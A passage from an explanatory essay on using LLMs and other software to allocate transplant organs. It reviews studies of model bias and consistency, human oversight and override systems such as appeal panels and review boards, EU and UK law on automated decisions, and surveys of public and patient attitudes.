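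Exceptions included Llama 4 Scout, which almost always chose the blameless patient, and GPT-5.4-mini, which gave the kidney to the other patient about a fifth of the time. The share of random choices also fell from 83% to 64% when the researchers asked every question in a separate conversation.

Hosseini and colleagues think the two studies fit together because the earlier patients differed in things that can properly count, such as age. That explains most of the 14 pairs, but it works less well for the three that differed only in drinking. The older models confidently chose the lighter drinker in those too, although nothing in the questions ruled out that drinking would affect the patient's prospects. The studies also tested different models, with only Llama 3.3 in both, and nobody seems to have run the newer models on the older pairs. The newest of the 12 models came out in April 2026,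 so later ones may behave differently again.

### Choosing from a real waiting list

Invented pairs of patients leave out most of what a real waiting list contains. In *Ethical AI on the Waitlist*, Murray, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Pro using OPTN's records of real kidney donors and candidates.

The models first had to judge whether a kidney suited a candidate. The researchers counted a match as suitable if the donor and candidate had compatible blood groups and were within 12.5 cm of each other in height and 15 kg in weight. Even when the instructions listed these criteria, the models were right only 80% to 88% of the time. Claude approved no unsuitable matches but rejected half of the suitable ones. A few lines of ordinary software would have made no mistakes, so there is little reason to use an LLM for this task, even though newer ones would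 probably do better.

The models then chose the best of 15 suitable candidates for each of 20 kidneys. Murray and colleagues checked whether the models chose each group in proportion to its share of the candidates. When the records left out blood group, height and weight, GPT-4o and Claude chose women disproportionately often, and Gemini chose men disproportionately often. Adding those facts brought all three closer to equal shares of men and women. GPT-4o and Claude chose ethnic minority candidates disproportionately often when the records left out those facts, while Gemini did so when the records included them.

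The results also depended on the task. When Gemini had to rank all 15 candidates, it put more Black candidates near the top without the medical facts than with them. When it had to pick only one, it chose Black candidates more often with the medical facts than without them. A hospital therefore couldn't measure a model's bias once and then correct for it, because changing the question or the form could reverse the bias.

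Twenty kidneys are too few to say much about any one group, and two of the ethnic groups had a single candidate each. Equal shares also aren't always fair, since a group whose members have waited longer may deserve a larger share. Some of the shifts may have been sensible. For one kidney, all three models ranked the two candidates with blood group AB lowest. People with AB blood can take a kidney from a donor of any blood group, so they have more chances of another offer.

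### How people choose, and how often they change their minds

The models' answers depended on irrelevant details, but people are not very consistent either. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about how they would choose between kidney patients. For half of them, more of something didn't always make a patient's case better or worse. They might, for instance, ignore drinking up to a certain level and count it against a patient only above that. Many simplified the choice by ignoring some facts or by giving each patient a point for every advantage. Six were unsure of some of their decisions, and four changed an opinion they had given earlier in the interview.

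In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues measured these changes of mind on a larger scale. They had 404 people choose between kidney patients in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each patient was described by eight facts, including the years of life a transplant would add, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Every session had 60 pairs of patients, and the same six pairs appeared twice in each session.

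Depending on the pair, people changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time on average. Someone who completed all five sessions saw each repeated pair ten times, so a rate of 20% means giving their less common answer twice. People were most consistent on pairs where seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. The participants were also conscientious, since the researchers kept only those of the original 1,410 who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

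Some participants relied on fewer facts in later sessions and seemed to be simplifying, while others changed without any clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues ask which answer an AI should learn from when the same person gives two. The later answer is better if the person has thought again and decided that old crimes shouldn't count, but the earlier one is better if they were tired the second time, and a record of choices doesn't show which happened.

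### Training a model on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues also tried to make models choose more like people. They had 132 people's choices, 40 from each, between patients who differed in age, drinking and dependent children. They trained four smaller open models on the first 30 choices from each person, 3,960 in all, and tested whether the models could predict the last ten.

The best of them, Qwen-3-14B, which has 14 billion adjustable numbers, improved from 58.0% to 76.7%. Guessing would score about 50%. A decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions that fits on a page, scored 77.6% after learning from the same choices. If the aim is only to reproduce public choices between patients described by three facts, the flow chart is the better tool, because anyone can read it and object to it.

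Neither could have come close to 100%, because people don't always give the same answer to a difficult pair. If they give their usual answer 85% of the time, even a perfect account of their views would get 15% of their answers wrong.

Before training, none of the four models ever chose to toss a coin instead of picking a patient. After training they often did, but mostly in different cases from people. More than 60% of their coin tosses came in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they failed to toss a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person did.

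Part of the reason may be that the models weren't told whose answer they were predicting. Suppose 25 out of 100 people toss a coin over a particular pair of patients. A model given only the two patients' details might learn this rate exactly and predict a coin toss for 25 of the 100 people. By chance, about six of those people would actually have tossed a coin. The model would be wrong in the other 19 of its coin-toss predictions and would also miss 19 of the 25 actual tosses, an error rate of 76% in each case.

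Some evidence suggests that people differ in this respect. When the researchers fitted a small neural network to each person, using 20 of that person's choices, it predicted 76% of their other choices, including decisions to toss a coin. A single network fitted to everyone predicted 67%. Most LLMs improved by only a few percentage points at best when their instructions included 20 of a person's choices, and GPT-4o got worse.

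A more serious possibility, which the published figures don't rule out, is that the trained models toss coins over easy pairs and confidently decide the hard ones. Dickerson and colleagues suggest training models to match the spread of people's answers to each pair rather than individual answers. Such a model could learn which pairs divide people, even if it could never predict which people would toss the coin.

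### What disagreement with people proves

The models differ most clearly from the public over dependent children, and it isn't obvious that the public is right. The Seattle committee also favoured fathers of large families, and critics attacked it for judging social worth. A model that ignores dependent children departs from the choices of most survey participants, but MELD, the formula that ranks American liver patients, ignores them too.

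The models were also closer than the public to British policy on blame, because they did not count a patient's old habit. British listing teams ask whether a patient is likely to start drinking again, and in Hosseini and colleagues' cases a doctor had said that a relapse was unlikely. People's judgements barely changed when the patient had no way of learning that the habit was dangerous, which is odd because it seems unfair to blame someone for a risk that nobody had told them about. The models' answers changed much more. They favoured the blameless patient 24% of the time when the other patient had known the risk, and 7.5% when that patient could not have known.

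Hosseini and colleagues found that the gap widens as models improve. In their check of written reasoning, the smaller models chose at random in 72% of cases and the most capable ones in 98%. The gap therefore seems unlikely to be a mistake that disappears in better models, though this doesn't show that the models are right. Developers train them to avoid answers that seem discriminatory, and that training may have a stronger effect on more capable models.

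The survey participants were also mostly Western and educated, and probably few of them had thought much about the question before. Their answers are evidence of what such people say when asked, but they could reach different conclusions after hearing the arguments. The interviews suggest this, since a fifth of the participants changed an opinion during one conversation.

Disagreement between models and people still matters on both easy and hard pairs. On easy pairs, nearly everyone chooses the same patient, and a model that chose the other would probably be malfunctioning, so these pairs make a good safety test. On hard pairs, nobody has authorised the model's answer. If an LLM gives weight to the hours a patient could work after a transplant, it is applying a value that no public body adopted and that patients never had a chance to oppose. Training the model to imitate survey answers wouldn't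 fix this. It would be better for a public body to settle the weights openly, as happened with kidney allocation in the United States, and then apply them.

Dickerson and colleagues object that a model which always gives the same answer hides reasonable disagreement. But consistency also benefits patients. MELD always ranks a score of 29 ahead of a score of 27, so a patient's place doesn't depend on who is choosing that day. A model could instead copy the public's disagreement by giving a patient whom 40% of people favour a 40% chance of the kidney, but this wouldn't necessarily be fairer, because some of that 40% may be acting on prejudice or a passing whim.

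This defence only works if the answers stay steady under changes that shouldn't matter. Asking the same 14 questions in a different order changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's usual answer to about six of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept all its usual answers when the researchers reordered the questions, swapped the patients or started fresh conversations. A written formula is unaffected by such changes. Steadiness is therefore a better argument for formulas than for LLMs, unless someone has tested the particular LLM this thoroughly.

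### The case for registering doubt

Even if a model is right to answer consistently, it can be wrong to present every answer with the same confidence. A committee that receives only a name can't tell whether the choice was obvious or whether a small change in the weights would have reversed it. Dickerson and colleagues recommend that models show several defensible answers and how often people would choose each. If a committee learned that people split 55 to 45 over two patients, it would have reason to look at them again. Dickerson and colleagues also recommend giving models a real option to defer, with staff recording and reviewing each deferral.

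The right response depends on where the doubt comes from. If a fact is missing, someone should find it out. If the two patients' claims are equal, a lottery is fair. If one patient's need is more urgent but the other would benefit more, a lottery would only avoid the question. Hadi Hosseini, who led the Penn State work, suggests that people may also toss a coin to avoid responsibility for the result. A machine has no reason to imitate a coin toss made for that purpose.

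Doubt about forecasts is the easiest kind to build into an allocation system. Pollack and colleagues describe a system for deciding how to place donor kidneys, including when to place them out of sequence. It acts only if the uncertainty in its predictions could not change the preferred action. It settles 93.5% of decisions by explicit medical criteria and passes the other 6.5% to a human or a more complex model. That share is small enough for people to give those cases serious attention.

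That method would miss a case like Ruth and Omar's, where the forecasts are certain but the values conflict. A system could catch such cases by checking whether different reasonable weights change the order. Suppose Ruth scores 10 for urgency and 7 for benefit, and Omar scores 6 and 9. If urgency counts for 70% of the total, Ruth leads by 9.1 to 6.9, and at 50% she still leads by 8.5 to 7.5. At 20%, Omar leads by 8.4 to 7.6. If the public has agreed that urgency should count for between 50% and 70%, Ruth should have the liver and the system has nothing to flag. If the agreed range is 20% to 70%, the system should report that the agreed values don't settle the case.

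## Whether a human should keep the last word

Most people who write about AI in transplantation want the machine to advise and a human to decide. The European Society for Organ Transplantation took this position in April 2026. Kourounis, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) set it out in *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation* for a working group of surgeons, physicians, ethicists, AI specialists and transplant recipients. The physician Lazarus (2026) agrees in *AI in organ transplantation should assist, not decide*, and several speakers at the *Third annual transplant AI symposium* stressed that clinicians should oversee AI. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) also write in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* that "The doctor still has to decide," although they want AI to help with moral judgements as well as forecasts.

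Kourounis and colleagues give several reasons. Doctors may follow a program's answer even when their own judgement is better, because the program's answer seems more objective. This automation bias is a greater risk for doctors who are inexperienced or short of time. Doctors who lean on AI may also lose skills, or never acquire them. Explanations don't reliably help, because a plausible explanation of a wrong answer can make a doctor more confident in it. Patients also tend to want a clinician to stay responsible.

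Only the last of these is directly a reason for a human to decide. Automation bias and fading skills affect people who work with a machine's advice, which is the arrangement the society recommends. If a machine had replaced the surgeon, the surgeon couldn't wrongly defer to it. The society suggests training that preserves independent judgement and regular practice with the AI switched off. Both might make an advised surgeon better, and a hospital also needs people who can take over if the software fails. But experiments are needed to find out whether an advised surgeon does better than the machine alone.

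### A second opinion

When AI gives a second opinion, the surgeon sees the patient's file and the machine's forecast, and can reject the forecast before acting. This arrangement fails if the surgeon follows a wrong forecast or rejects a correct one.

For some dying donors, the liver is usable only if the heart stops soon enough. Surgeons correctly predicted whether it would 65% of the time, and a model did so 75% of the time. Suppose that, out of 100 donors, the surgeon and the model are both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. They disagree on the other 30, and the model is right on 20 of those.

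| How the surgeon settles the 30 disagreements | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps the first opinion | 65 |
| Tosses a coin | 70 on average |
| Always follows the model | 75 |
| Always knows which forecast to trust | 85 |

The surgeon must pick the right side in more than two-thirds of the disagreements to improve on the model. A surgeon who picks the right side in only half of them will still do better than without the AI, and may reasonably feel that it is helping, but the model alone would have done better.

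*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. People with AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. The experiments covered many kinds of task and used systems that are now several years old. Newer systems don't obviously make the human's job easier, because a more accurate model will be right in more of its disagreements with the person.

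Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) had 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnose six written cases with advice from an LLM. All of them had taken a course on using AI. Those given sound advice throughout scored 85%, while those given advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%. No group worked without AI, so some of the gap may come from the second group missing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice. A system in real use would also be wrong far less than half the time. But rarer errors may be harder to catch, because a surgeon who has seen 99 good forecasts has little reason to doubt the next one.

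There is also evidence that doctors' skills may fade when they use AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to point out precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, so other changes over the same period may explain the drop.

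Transplant researchers have mostly compared people with models, without measuring what people decide after seeing a model's prediction. A hospital could start to measure this at little expense by having surgeons record their own forecast before they see the model's. After a few hundred donors, it would know how often its surgeons changed their minds and whether they were right to.

### The power to override

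A human who can override the machine sees its answer before it takes effect, and may have information that the machine lacks. An override can fail because nobody uses it when they should, or because people use it too freely for their own patients, as seems to have happened with heart allocation in the United States.

The American rules sort adults waiting for a heart into six levels of urgency, with status 1 the highest. A hospital that thinks the rules understate a patient's urgency can claim a higher status. The patient gets it immediately, and a regional board reviews the claim afterwards. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests*, examined the claims hospitals made for 11,508 patients between October 2018 and May 2025. The boards approved 96.9% of them. Claims took a median of three days to reach the board, and by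 then 26% of the patients had a new heart.

They included 174 patients whose claims the boards later rejected. Eighty-six of these had received hearts at status 2, and without the claim 43 of them would have been at status 4 and 24 at status 6. Ahn and colleagues had the offer records for 163 of the 174 hearts, and calculated that 11,374 other candidates could have been offered one of them first. About 70 people were ahead in line for each heart, but only one of them could have received it, so at most 163 people missed out on a particular heart because of the rejected claims. Within six weeks, 1.4% of those passed over had died or become too ill for a transplant, while 34% had received another heart. Nobody can tell how many of the deaths a different allocation would have prevented.

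The approved claims may matter more because there are so many. Hospitals now use exceptions for about 30% to 40% of listings, and earlier research cited by Ahn and colleagues found that patients listed this way are less likely to die waiting than patients who meet the standard criteria. That could be partly because the higher status gets them a heart sooner, but hospitals may also be exaggerating how ill their patients are.

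Ahn and colleagues want the boards to decide before a patient receives the higher status. But some patients cannot wait. Even with that status, 124 died or became too ill for a transplant before a board reviewed their claims. An advance review would therefore have to take hours instead of days.

### Appeals to a panel

Britain already does something close to that for its most urgent liver patients. Its National Appeals Panel hears cases that fall outside the listing criteria. The six liver transplant hospitals that didn't bring the case have one vote each, and four votes in favour are enough to approve it. Panel members read the documents and discuss them by email or telephone, and they have 12 hours to reply if the patient is super-urgent.

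From 2011 to 2020, hospitals sent the panel 149 appeals. It approved 118 of the 139 for adults and all ten for children. Of the approved adults, 95 had a transplant, while most of the others grew too ill, died or had an unknown outcome. Survival among the 95 was 98% after one year and 90% after five, although a fifth of them were on a ventilator at the time of the operation. Recent national survival figures for adults having a first, non-urgent transplant are about 95% and 83%.

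The comparison makes the panel look somewhat better than it should, because its patients were fairly young, with a median age of 39, and the two sets of figures come from different years. It is still good evidence that the listing rules alone would have excluded people who could do well. It doesn't show that only humans could have identified them, and nobody knows how the 19 adults the panel refused would have done.

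Most of those 19 had cancer. Others had conditions such as severe alcoholic hepatitis, for which French doctors found that the usual six-month wait was causing deaths. The panel turned these patients down because the benefit was uncertain or there was no precedent. It was free to depart from the rules but seems to have been reluctant to do so when there was little evidence. A model trained on past cases would also struggle with such patients.

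Appeals can also show which rules need changing. If hospitals keep winning appeals for the same rare disease, NHSBT can add it to the criteria, so hospitals won't have to appeal for later patients who have it.

The panel cannot help a patient whose hospital doesn't submit the case. Each approval also means that somebody else will eventually wait longer, and nobody speaks for that person. The panel deals with listing, so it couldn't help Sarah Meredith, who wanted to challenge her rank.

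In the United States, a hospital can challenge a liver patient's rank by requesting an exception score from the National Liver Review Board. Before May 2019, 11 regional boards granted these scores. *Fair is fair* describes a study of nearly 79,000 patients from 2005 to 2012, in which exceptions were most common in the regions where livers were least scarce. Patients with exceptions for liver cancer also did better than other patients on the list. OPTN replaced the regional boards with a national one and set standard scores for the common diagnoses.

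Software now approves a request without a reviewer if the patient meets the written criteria and the hospital accepts the standard score. Foutz (2022), in *National Liver Review Board Two Year Post-Acuity Implementation Report*, found that automatic approvals had risen from 20% to 32% of first requests and from 26% to 69% of renewals. Specialists review the rest. A hospital whose request is denied can appeal to the same reviewers, then to a separate appeals team, and finally to a subcommittee of OPTN's liver committee.

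In the two years from February 2020, the reviewers approved 87.8% of first requests for adults with liver cancer and 64.3% for adults with other conditions. They took a median of less than four days. Patients with and without exceptions now fare about equally well on the waiting list. The national board may be largely responsible for this, but OPTN also changed how it shares livers between regions in February 2020, and the pandemic began a month later.

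A more recent analysis, UPMC's *Denied Candidates for MELD Score Exception Requests for Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026), describes 4,179 requests that software had not approved automatically, all for patients with liver cancer. Human reviewers approved 84%. The patients they refused had almost three times the blood level of alpha-fetoprotein, a marker of aggressive cancer. Scott Biggins, a co-author who chairs OPTN's liver committee, concludes that automation hasn't gone too far, because people are still catching the difficult cases.

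The reviewers do seem to respond to something medically important. But software can read the same blood test, so the difference doesn't show that the decision needed a person. The researchers also left out requests that were supposed to get human review but went through because no reviewer had answered within 21 days.

Written rules keep replacing the board's discretion. OPTN's *National Liver Review Board (NLRB) Updates Related to Transplant Oncology* proposes guidance for two more kinds of cancer. Such guidance makes reviewers more consistent, and once it is precise enough, software could apply it. Reviewers would then decide only the unusual cases, where past records are least useful.

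### A machine that checks the committee against itself

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose a different role for AI. They describe a kidney surgeon who took a call at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which patient would get a dead donor's kidney. The surgeon was groggy, had no time to read the charts, and presumably liked some of the patients more than others.

Their method starts by asking the public and medical staff which facts about patients should and shouldn't count. The surgeon, now rested, then chooses between hundreds of pairs of patients in which the relevant facts conflict. One patient might be younger, for example, while the other has waited longer. Software fits a model to these choices, leaves out facts such as race that people agree are irrelevant, and tries to correct for ignorance and confusion. The next time the phone rings at night, the surgeon picks a patient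 and then sees the model's prediction of whom they would have picked if rested and well informed. If the two differ, the surgeon has a reason to think again or call a colleague.

A selection committee could use the same method. Suppose it has refused eight of the last ten patients who missed several appointments, and now wants to list a man who missed six because he had no car. The software flags the inconsistency, a member mentions that the man's daughter now drives him, and the committee lists him and records why. If nobody can name a difference, the committee has probably been unfair, either to him or to the eight. The method would also suit cases in Britain where a hospital chooses who receives a liver.

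The human decides first and can change the decision until the organ goes to someone, and so is less tempted to copy the machine. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think the machine's agreement should make the surgeon more confident, which is reasonable if the worry is tiredness. But if the surgeon has always been too hard on drinkers, the model will be too, and their agreement may mean little. Leaving out race doesn't fully remove bias either, because a postcode can stand in for race. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg would measure any remaining gap between groups and correct for it.

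The method could also discourage good changes of mind. If a French hospital had trained such a model on its old decisions, the software would have flagged the first transplant for a patient who had recently been drinking as inconsistent with the team's past decisions. Some of the warnings would also be noise, because people often choose differently between the same two patients when asked again within two weeks.

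Critics fear that people who rely on a moral AI will lose the ability to judge for themselves. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg call such dangers "overblown", but they wrote before the colonoscopy results, which make that view harder to accept. Still, noticing a growth on a screen is a very different skill from weighing two people's claims.

### What the law requires

European law limits hospitals' freedom to let software decide alone. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. It allows exceptions for explicit consent, contracts, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. If the decision uses health data, it also requires explicit consent or a substantial public interest. A country could therefore let software allocate organs by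 itself, but it would need a legal basis and safeguards for patients.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the proposal would abandon a structure that forbids such decisions with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft by the member states appeared to have dropped that change by March. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states agreed their position in October. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that negotiations between the EU institutions come next, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

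The EU AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for "high-risk" systems, which Kourounis and colleagues expect to include most AI used in transplantation. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. These requirements apply to the system and the hospital, and don't guarantee each patient a human decision. They are not yet in force. According to the law firm Cooley, a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules for AI in medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028.

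Britain used to have almost the same Article 22 as the EU, which largely prohibited solely automated decisions, according to the law firm Freshfields. Since 5 February 2026 the law has been more permissive and has relied more on safeguards, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". If such a decision has serious effects, the organisation must tell the person about it and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use health data remain more restricted, on much the same terms as in the EU.

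Draft guidance from the UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), sets out what makes human involvement "meaningful". According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), someone must review each decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant facts, understand the system and have the authority to change the outcome. Spot-checking decisions or having designed the system doesn't count. The guidance says the allocation of medical interventions may have a serious enough effect to be covered.

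It is unclear how this applies to Britain's liver score. The guidance exempts software that only applies a simple rule people have already set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts. NHSBT could say the score is such a rule, but the software predicts how long each patient will live, which is closer to the guidance's example of a lettings platform that assesses how risky each applicant is.

NHSBT could also point out that a surgeon decides whether to accept each liver. However, the surgeon decides only for the patient who receives the offer, so when 60-year-old Frank gets a liver ahead of 30-year-old Leila, nobody has thought about Leila. If the law treats her place in line as an automated decision about her, she should be able to put her case to a person and contest the result.

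### Huq's alternative

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision. Humans might be more accurate across the population. People might need to take part in decisions about them and hear the reasons. Machines might fail to treat people as individuals, or their use might harm society more widely. Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right, and would usually instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Patients could then challenge a machine that was inaccurate or discriminatory, but couldn't insist on replacing it with a person.

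For Leila, Huq's right would be more useful. A doctor who reviewed her rank could confirm that the software had added up her score correctly, and she would still come after Frank, because the fault is in the five-year limit. If she challenged the limit and won, every younger patient would benefit. But she might die before the case was decided, so a patient organisation would probably have to bring it.

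Huq's proposal is less help to a man whom software has kept off the transplant list because it predicts he will drink again. The prediction may be well calibrated for people like him, but his complaint is that he has stopped drinking. He needs someone who will listen to him and can change the decision. That supports a right to a human decision in cases like his, a much narrower right than the general one Huq rejects.

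### What a signature is worth

Suppose a hospital uses software to decide which patients to put on the transplant waiting list, and a doctor signs 60 of its decisions in an hour. Each patient gets a letter with a doctor's name on it. With a minute for each decision, the doctor might notice an obvious error, such as an adult's weight recorded as seven kilograms, but software could check for that too. Patients can ask the doctor for reasons, but the doctor can only repeat the software's output. Defenders of human decisions want much more answerability than this.

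The signature could even leave the patient worse off. Britain's new rules give patients the rights to respond, obtain human intervention and contest a decision only if it is solely automated. A hospital could therefore deny a patient these rights by passing off the signature as meaningful human involvement. The draft guidance would not accept a one-minute glance, but the patient would first have to find out that the review was that brief. In a draft impact assessment, ICO (2026) notes evidence that organisations are already inconsistent about making human involvement meaningful.

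A doctor may approve all of the software's decisions because they are sound, or because the doctor isn't checking them. To find out, the hospital could add invented files containing deliberate errors, such as another patient's blood results or an omitted caregiver, and count how many the doctor catches. A doctor who catches most of them is protecting patients, even in a month when the real files contain no mistakes. If the doctor catches hardly any, they would make better use of the review time by meeting some of the patients the software turned down, with the power to correct their files and reopen their cases.

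## What people prefer, and whether younger generations differ

In a British survey, most respondents accepted using AI to allocate livers, and even more wanted a transplant committee to be able to overrule it. Quoting only the first result overstates the public's enthusiasm for machine decisions. Answers change with the wording of the question, with what people are told about the machine's accuracy, and perhaps with age.

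### A British survey about livers

Before ChatGPT became popular, Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues surveyed 172 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Of these, 69.2% found AI in liver allocation at least slightly acceptable, compared with 84.3% for AI in medicine generally. Most thought a machine would be less biased (82%) and more consistent (89%) than a human. But 73.3% thought it would pay less attention to the nuances of a case, and 61.6% agreed that AI would dehumanise healthcare.

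Of the 172 people, 119 found AI acceptable and 106 feared dehumanised care, so at least 53 held both views. People who felt this fear more strongly found AI less acceptable, and the fear predicted their answers better than their views on bias or nuance did. Whether they expected AI to be consistent made no clear difference, although consistency is one of the best arguments for a formula.

The researchers also asked people to divide 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker. Accuracy came first, followed by impartiality, consistency, interpretability (whether anyone can understand how it decides) and empathy. This order seems to favour machines, but the list left out answerability, which is very important to defenders of human decisions.

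In the survey, 87.2% agreed that a committee should be able to override the AI, including at least 97 of the 119 who found AI acceptable. This is evidence of support for a machine under human control, but it provides little evidence about whether people would support a machine that decides alone.

The sample is small, so the 69.2% could be off by about seven percentage points in either direction by chance. People who answer surveys online may also be more comfortable with computers than people who don't, and a larger online sample wouldn't correct any such bias. Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues call the study a pilot and think it mostly captured intuitive reactions. Many participants probably didn't know that software had been ranking British liver patients since 2018, using the Transplant Benefit Score. Someone who did know would compare AI with that score rather than with a committee of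 doctors.

### People who have had a transplant

Newer studies have asked patients for their views. *Assessing knowledge and perception of artificial intelligence in solid organ transplantation* (Liaigre, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 218 French transplant recipients and 92 professionals. The average opinion of AI was 5.8 out of 10 among patients and 6.2 among professionals. Of the patients who chose among four possible uses of AI, 58% most wanted it to match donors with recipients, the use that raises the hardest moral questions.

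The patients may not have had those questions in mind. On average, they rated their knowledge of AI in transplantation at 0.5 out of 10, and only 20 had heard of it. They may have taken "matching" to mean finding a compatible organ rather than deciding who goes without one. All of them had already received an organ, on average nine years earlier. People still on the waiting list, and the families of those who died on it, might answer differently.

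When the researchers asked the French patients what risks they saw, about 9% named dehumanised medicine. In Britain, 61.6% agreed with a statement that AI would cause it. The two groups differed in other ways, and many French patients skipped the open questions, but part of the gap probably comes from the difference in question format, because people agree with many worries they wouldn't have thought of themselves.

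The same worry appears in longer interviews. *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems* describes 36 interviews with kidney recipients and the people who support them at a German hospital. Twenty-eight feared that AI might depersonalise care, and participants stressed that doctors should make the final decisions. However, the interviews were about care after a transplant, when a patient and doctor may have known each other for years. Kourounis and colleagues cite similar research among British recipients, who were generally open to AI but wary of leaving it unsupervised when the stakes were high.

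Evidence from patients is still limited. The review *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in heart and lung transplantation* reports that patients' attitudes depend on their earlier experiences, how well staff communicate, and whether a recommendation seems explainable.

### Respect when a machine refuses

In *Medical AI and human dignity* (2022), Formosa, Rogers and colleagues tested whether people feel less respected when a machine decides. They asked 478 North Americans to each imagine two or three medical situations. In some, the participant needed a kidney or a ventilator, and either a "healthcare professional" or an "AI healthcare app" gave or refused it based on the same information.

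| Average rating | Human gives it | AI gives it | Human refuses it | AI refuses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated with respect and dignity (1–5) | 3.55 | 3.37 | 3.06 | 2.80 |
| Felt dehumanised (1–5) | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.01 | 3.52 |
| Trusted the decision-maker (1–5) | 3.63 | 3.14 | 3.23 | 2.70 |
| Thought it the right one to decide (1–7) | 4.92 | 4.28 | 4.61 | 3.66 |

People trusted the AI less, thought it less suitable to decide and felt more dehumanised by it, whatever the result. But the differences in respect between human and AI were small enough to be due to chance, and getting the kidney or ventilator affected respect more than who decided. The AI scored lower on respect both times, so a bigger study might well confirm a small effect.

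The answers about respect and dehumanisation are hard to reconcile. Participants felt more dehumanised when an AI gave them what they needed than when a human refused it, yet they didn't feel significantly less respected. One explanation is that participants who reported feeling dehumanised were partly describing what a program does. One question, for example, was whether the decision-maker was treating the participant as an object. Someone could truthfully say that software treated them this way and not feel insulted. Some participants wrote that an app can neither respect nor disrespect anyone.

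Whether a human or an AI decided made more difference to how respected people felt when the decision was a diagnosis. People who imagined learning whether they had skin cancer, an eye disease or an anxiety disorder felt clearly less respected when an AI made the diagnosis, whether or not it found anything. Tasioulas suggested nearly the reverse, that it may hardly matter who diagnoses a cancer if the diagnosis is right. Perhaps patients expect a doctor to examine them and listen to their symptoms, but don't expect to meet whoever ranks a waiting list.

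The word "app" may have lowered the machine's ratings because it suggests something on a phone. People might respond better to a national system with published rules. The experiment also can't reproduce the situation of someone who has spent two years on dialysis and has just learned that a kidney went to a stranger instead.

### Distrusting the adviser and taking the advice

People also trust a machine less than a human who gives the same moral advice. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments. In the first, 1,008 British adults read dilemmas in which one death would save several people. In one dilemma, someone could redirect poisonous gas from a room with six patients into a room with one soldier. Participants then read advice that they were told came from either a human expert or an AI. They trusted the AI less,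 were less willing to rely on it in future, and would have blamed someone more for following its advice. Even when they agreed with the AI, they were more likely to see the agreement as a fluke.

Myers and Everett also found that people expect AI to give utilitarian advice. Participants tended to distrust utilitarian advisers, human or AI, especially when the plan used one person's death as a means of saving others. This is a problem for defenders of allocation machines, whose best argument is that the machines save more lives. But refusing someone a liver is closer to the dilemma with the gas, in which the death is a side effect. In such dilemmas, 70.3% of answers favoured saving the larger group.

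People take a machine's advice even when they distrust it. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people advice on everyday choices between helping themselves and helping others. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy, but advice labelled as coming from an LLM changed their judgements just as much. In a second experiment, participants talked to a real LLM that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or poor advice at first. The quality of this early advice made no difference to how persuasive the LLM's later advice was. A patient who tells a pollster that no machine should rank people might therefore still accept a machine's ranking, although the stakes in these experiments were far lower.

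Some objections to machines may be objections to what the machines decided. *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* reports three experiments in which people's reactions to an AI's verdict depended about as much on whether it fitted their moral and political values as on their general attitude to AI. Someone who thinks young patients should come first may dislike the British liver score and conclude that software shouldn't rank patients, when a formula that counted survival over a longer period would satisfy them.

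### How the question changes the answer

Drezga-Kleiminger and colleagues asked whether AI was acceptable without mentioning a human alternative. People often prefer humans but can't say why, and the researchers didn't want that to skew the answers against AI. They accept that this choice may have made the answers more favourable to AI. An earlier kidney study they cite asked people to choose between AI and human decision-makers, and the answers were fairly evenly split.

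The two results are compatible. Someone who rates AI at five and a committee at seven on a seven-point scale of acceptability counts as a supporter of AI if asked only about AI, but as an opponent if asked which should decide.

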